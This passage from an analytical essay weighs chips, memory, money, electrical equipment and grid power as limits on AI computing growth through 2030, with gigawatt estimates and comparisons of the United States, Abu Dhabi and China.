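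A single buyer can grow much faster than TSMC as a whole by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Together, those chips have the computing power of 2 million H100s. If they are as efficient as the chips at Abilene, they need about 2.2 GW, slightly more than all the on-site power running at US data centers in mid-2026. Google would have little use for that many chips without the power to run them.

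An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer that carries data between them. Joining these parts is called advanced packaging, and it needs its own factories. All About Industries reports that the bottleneck in AI hardware is shifting toward memory, interposers and the other parts around the processor.

By late 2026, AI was taking about half of the world's memory supply, so it can at most double its share by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. After that, AI's memory supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity.

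Newer AI chips also use more memory. A rack of 72 GB200 chips holds 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and a rack of 72 later GB300s holds 20.7, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The speed of that memory often limits how fast a model can answer. In Epoch AI's example of a trillion-parameter model, the rack must read about 500 gigabytes from memory each time it adds one token to the replies it is writing. At most practical settings, this takes longer than the calculations. Training processes many tokens in parallel, so its speed depends more on how fast the chips calculate.

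### Money and demand

Capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion, and it expects more than $1 trillion in 2027. Shortages of chips and power evidently didn't keep companies from spending as much as Epoch AI had projected, though the spending total also counts chips that are in storage.

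Customers would probably use more computing if it existed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that AI systems process has been growing about tenfold a year. At the end of 2025, there was probably enough capacity for short requests. Nvidia's newest chips could generate up to 20 billion tokens a second if all requests were short, but only about 500 million if requests were as long as those of some AI agents. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is near, especially for agents, but warns that its demand estimates are very uncertain.

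It is less clear that AI developers can keep paying for this growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, and its spending is growing fourfold each year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $640 billion a year, more than half of what Epoch AI expects in total capital spending for 2027. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's computing. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as total chip production.

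In 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimated that capital spending on behalf of the two companies, mostly by Amazon and Microsoft, was about $100 billion a year, five times the two companies' revenue. Revenue has since grown very fast. According to Ostrovsky, the fastest-growing frontier company has increased its revenue roughly tenfold a year. If growth slows to two- or threefold, lenders and shareholders may not want to fund data centers on the scale now planned.

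### Electrical equipment and labor

Electrical equipment is a small share of data center spending, but a missing transformer can delay the rest of a project. McKinsey, a consulting firm, expects companies to spend $6.7 trillion on AI and cloud computing from 2025 through 2030, according to The Information. That includes $4.4 trillion for chips, servers and storage, and nearly $1 trillion for electrical and mechanical equipment and fiber networks combined.

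An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers for the Abilene site were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. Larry Ellison had said the site could grow to 20 buildings, but the Texas grid could supply only eight until someone built new transmission lines. That would take several years, and until then more chips would have made no difference to the other 12 buildings.

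Labor looks like a smaller problem, at least for the next few years. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and the Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that large salary offers can draw enough of them to data centers. Much of the cost would fall on people building houses or factories, who would have to pay more for the same workers.

### From chips to gigawatts

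Converting a year's output of AI chips into gigawatts makes it possible to compare chips with power. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and chips do about 40% more calculations per watt each year. The power needed for each year's new chips therefore grows by:

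2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year

If sales grew at that rate in earlier years too, the chips sold in 2025 make up 1 − 1/1.8, or 44%, of the total:

30 GW × 0.44 ≈ 13.3 GW

If the power needed by each year's new AI chips grows 1.8 times a year, the chips sold in 2026 would need 24 GW. For later years, TSMC's forecast that its AI chip revenue will grow about 57% a year is a more cautious guide. If the power those chips need grows at the same rate, the 2026 output would need 21 GW and the 2029 output 81 GW.

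The United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in May 2025, while EPRI assumed that the country had half of AI data center capacity. The table uses both shares.

For power supply, the table uses Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' forecast of about 15 GW of new accredited grid capacity a year, rising toward 20 GW by 2030, and assumes that data centers get two thirds of it. It then adds on-site power. The on-site figures for 2026 and 2027 are based on Thomas's forecasts. For 2028 and 2029, the low figure spreads S&P Global's forecast for the decade evenly, and the high figure assumes that on-site plants serve half of the new data centers that SemiAnalysis expects.

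| Year | World output of AI chips | US share of that output | New US power for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21 GW | 10–16 GW | 11 GW |
| 2027 | 33 GW | 16–25 GW | 12–20 GW |
| 2028 | 51 GW | 26–39 GW | 17–32 GW |
| 2029 | 81 GW | 40–61 GW | 19–43 GW |

In 2026, which limit binds depends on the US share of chips. If the US gets half of them, it has just enough power, and chips are the limit. If it gets three quarters, it is about 5 GW short of power.

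The limit on power is somewhat looser than the table suggests. Grid operators don't refuse every data center for which they lack matching capacity, and PJM is already more than 6 GW short of its own target. Flexible demand could loosen the limit further. Half of the 76 GW in the Duke estimate, spread over four years, would add more than 9 GW a year, enough to close the gap in 2026 and most or all of it in 2027. But few grid operators will offer suitable terms before 2027.

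The result for 2028 and 2029 depends most on the assumption about spending. At $38 billion per gigawatt, data centers for all the chips made in 2028 would cost about $2 trillion, and those for chips made in 2029 about $3.1 trillion. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year after 2027, it would pay for only about 26 GW a year worldwide, of which 13 to 20 GW would be in the United States. Money would then be the limit, since even the low forecast for US power would cover nearly all of the US data centers.

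Nvidia's newer Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as the previous generation, according to S&P Global. Chips account for about 40% of a data center's power, so running a million Rubins could take 5.8 gigawatts in total. Factories could therefore make too few chips to meet demand, and those chips could still need more power than is available.

But each Rubin also does much more work per watt, so a developer that can't get more power can still add computing by replacing its old chips. If efficiency improves 40% a year, replacing four-year-old chips yields 3.8 times as much computing from the same grid connection. A power shortage would therefore slow the growth of AI computing without stopping it.

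### Can companies pay their way around the shortage?

CSIS made the clearest case for the fifth premise, calling electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Its main evidence was that data center developers cared more about getting power quickly than about its price or access to land. But CSIS also found that developers who didn't need to be near users were moving to new regions. Data center capacity was on course to more than double in 29 states. This is good evidence that power determines where in the country companies build, but weaker evidence that it determines how much they build.

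SemiAnalysis agrees that the grid is a bottleneck and thinks the problem extends beyond PJM. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, which found that 13 of 23 areas could run short of capacity within ten years. But they forecast that the US data center buildout will quadruple between 2026 and 2030, because they expect developers to generate their own power. If they are right, the grid will affect how developers get power more than how much computing they build.

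Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, by Anson Ho and three colleagues, goes further, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky made a similar argument in July 2026. Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too.

If on-site generators cost $3 billion per gigawatt, doubling their price would make a $38 billion, one-gigawatt data center 8% more expensive. Judging by McKinsey's cost breakdown, doubling the price of chips and other computer equipment would make it about two thirds more expensive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that power is such a small part of the total cost that any amount an AI developer can secure is worth billions.

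When transformer factories are already running at full capacity, a company that pays more gets its equipment sooner, but another customer waits longer. Meta could afford almost any electricity price, yet it has had finished buildings in Ohio and Louisiana waiting for power plants. Ostrovsky also notes that data centers would already be making their demand flexible if it were easy, and says only that the United States will "probably" increase supply fast enough.

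Over several years, high prices bring more supply. Bloom Energy planned to double its production of fuel cells during 2026, and developers' plans for gas engines more than tripled in six months. The United States has also built power plants much faster in the past. CSIS notes that companies added over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. Turbine makers can't support that pace now, but it shows that the country can connect far more capacity than it does today.

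Epoch AI's argument is most convincing for a single frontier developer, which needs a few gigawatts and can outbid almost anyone. For the industry as a whole, CSIS is closer to the truth until equipment makers catch up with demand. Works in Progress argues that the US has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers.

### China has the power but not the chips

If power were the main limit on AI computing, China should be far ahead. It connected 429 GW of new power plants in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI hubs in 2025, found that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

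The tenfold figure exaggerates the difference, because 83% of the new capacity was wind and solar. The rest included 54 GW of coal and gas. Rating the coal and gas at 75% and all the wind and solar as solar, at 7%, as in PJM, gives about 65 GW of dependable capacity. That is more than four times what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in a year. Chinese conditions differ from PJM's, but the true ratio is probably higher because wind would count for more than solar.

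Even so, China had only 14% of the world's advanced AI computing in May 2025, less than a fifth of the American share. Its six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. China added an enormous amount of power, but its AI computing did not grow to match because Chinese companies couldn't buy or make enough advanced chips. China's experience is the best real-world test of the fifth premise, and it contradicts that premise.

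For now, keeping pace with China depends more on chips than on electricity. Power would matter much more if China could get the chips. If a power shortage held the growth of American AI computing to 1.5x a year while China's grew 2.5x a year, China would close the gap in a little over three years. The United States would probably have some warning, since Chinese chip production would have to rise first.

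Computing power is also only one measure of pace. A developer with better methods can train a strong model on fewer chips, so China could keep up in model quality even with less computing power, and building data centers in the Gulf wouldn't change that.

### The limit in each place and period

The tightest limit depends on the place and the year.

| Place | 2026–2027 | 2028–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| United States as a whole | Chips and memory, with power close behind | Power, unless spending slows |
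| Northern Virginia | Power and transmission | Power and transmission |
| Texas | Chips and electrical equipment | On-site generators and transmission |
| Abu Dhabi | US chip licenses | Chip licenses, then power plants |
| China | Advanced chips | Advanced chips, unless supply improves |

The entries for 2026 and 2027 are more certain, because most of the chip factories and power plants that will matter by then already exist or are under construction. In that time, a company short of power can do little except install engines or fuel cells, accept a flexible grid connection, or move to another state. Chips are also scarce, so a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi in 2027 is probably one that another company could have used in Texas.

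Power could become the binding limit in the United States in 2028. If the country gets half of the world's new chips that year and on-site power grows only slowly, about 9 GW of chips will have no electricity. A data center abroad would then add to the world's computing by using chips that would otherwise sit in storage. The first gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi, due to be complete between late 2028 and early 2029, could take about a ninth of them if Washington licensed the exports. Frontier developers would probably own few of the idle chips, because they can outbid most other customers for the available power.
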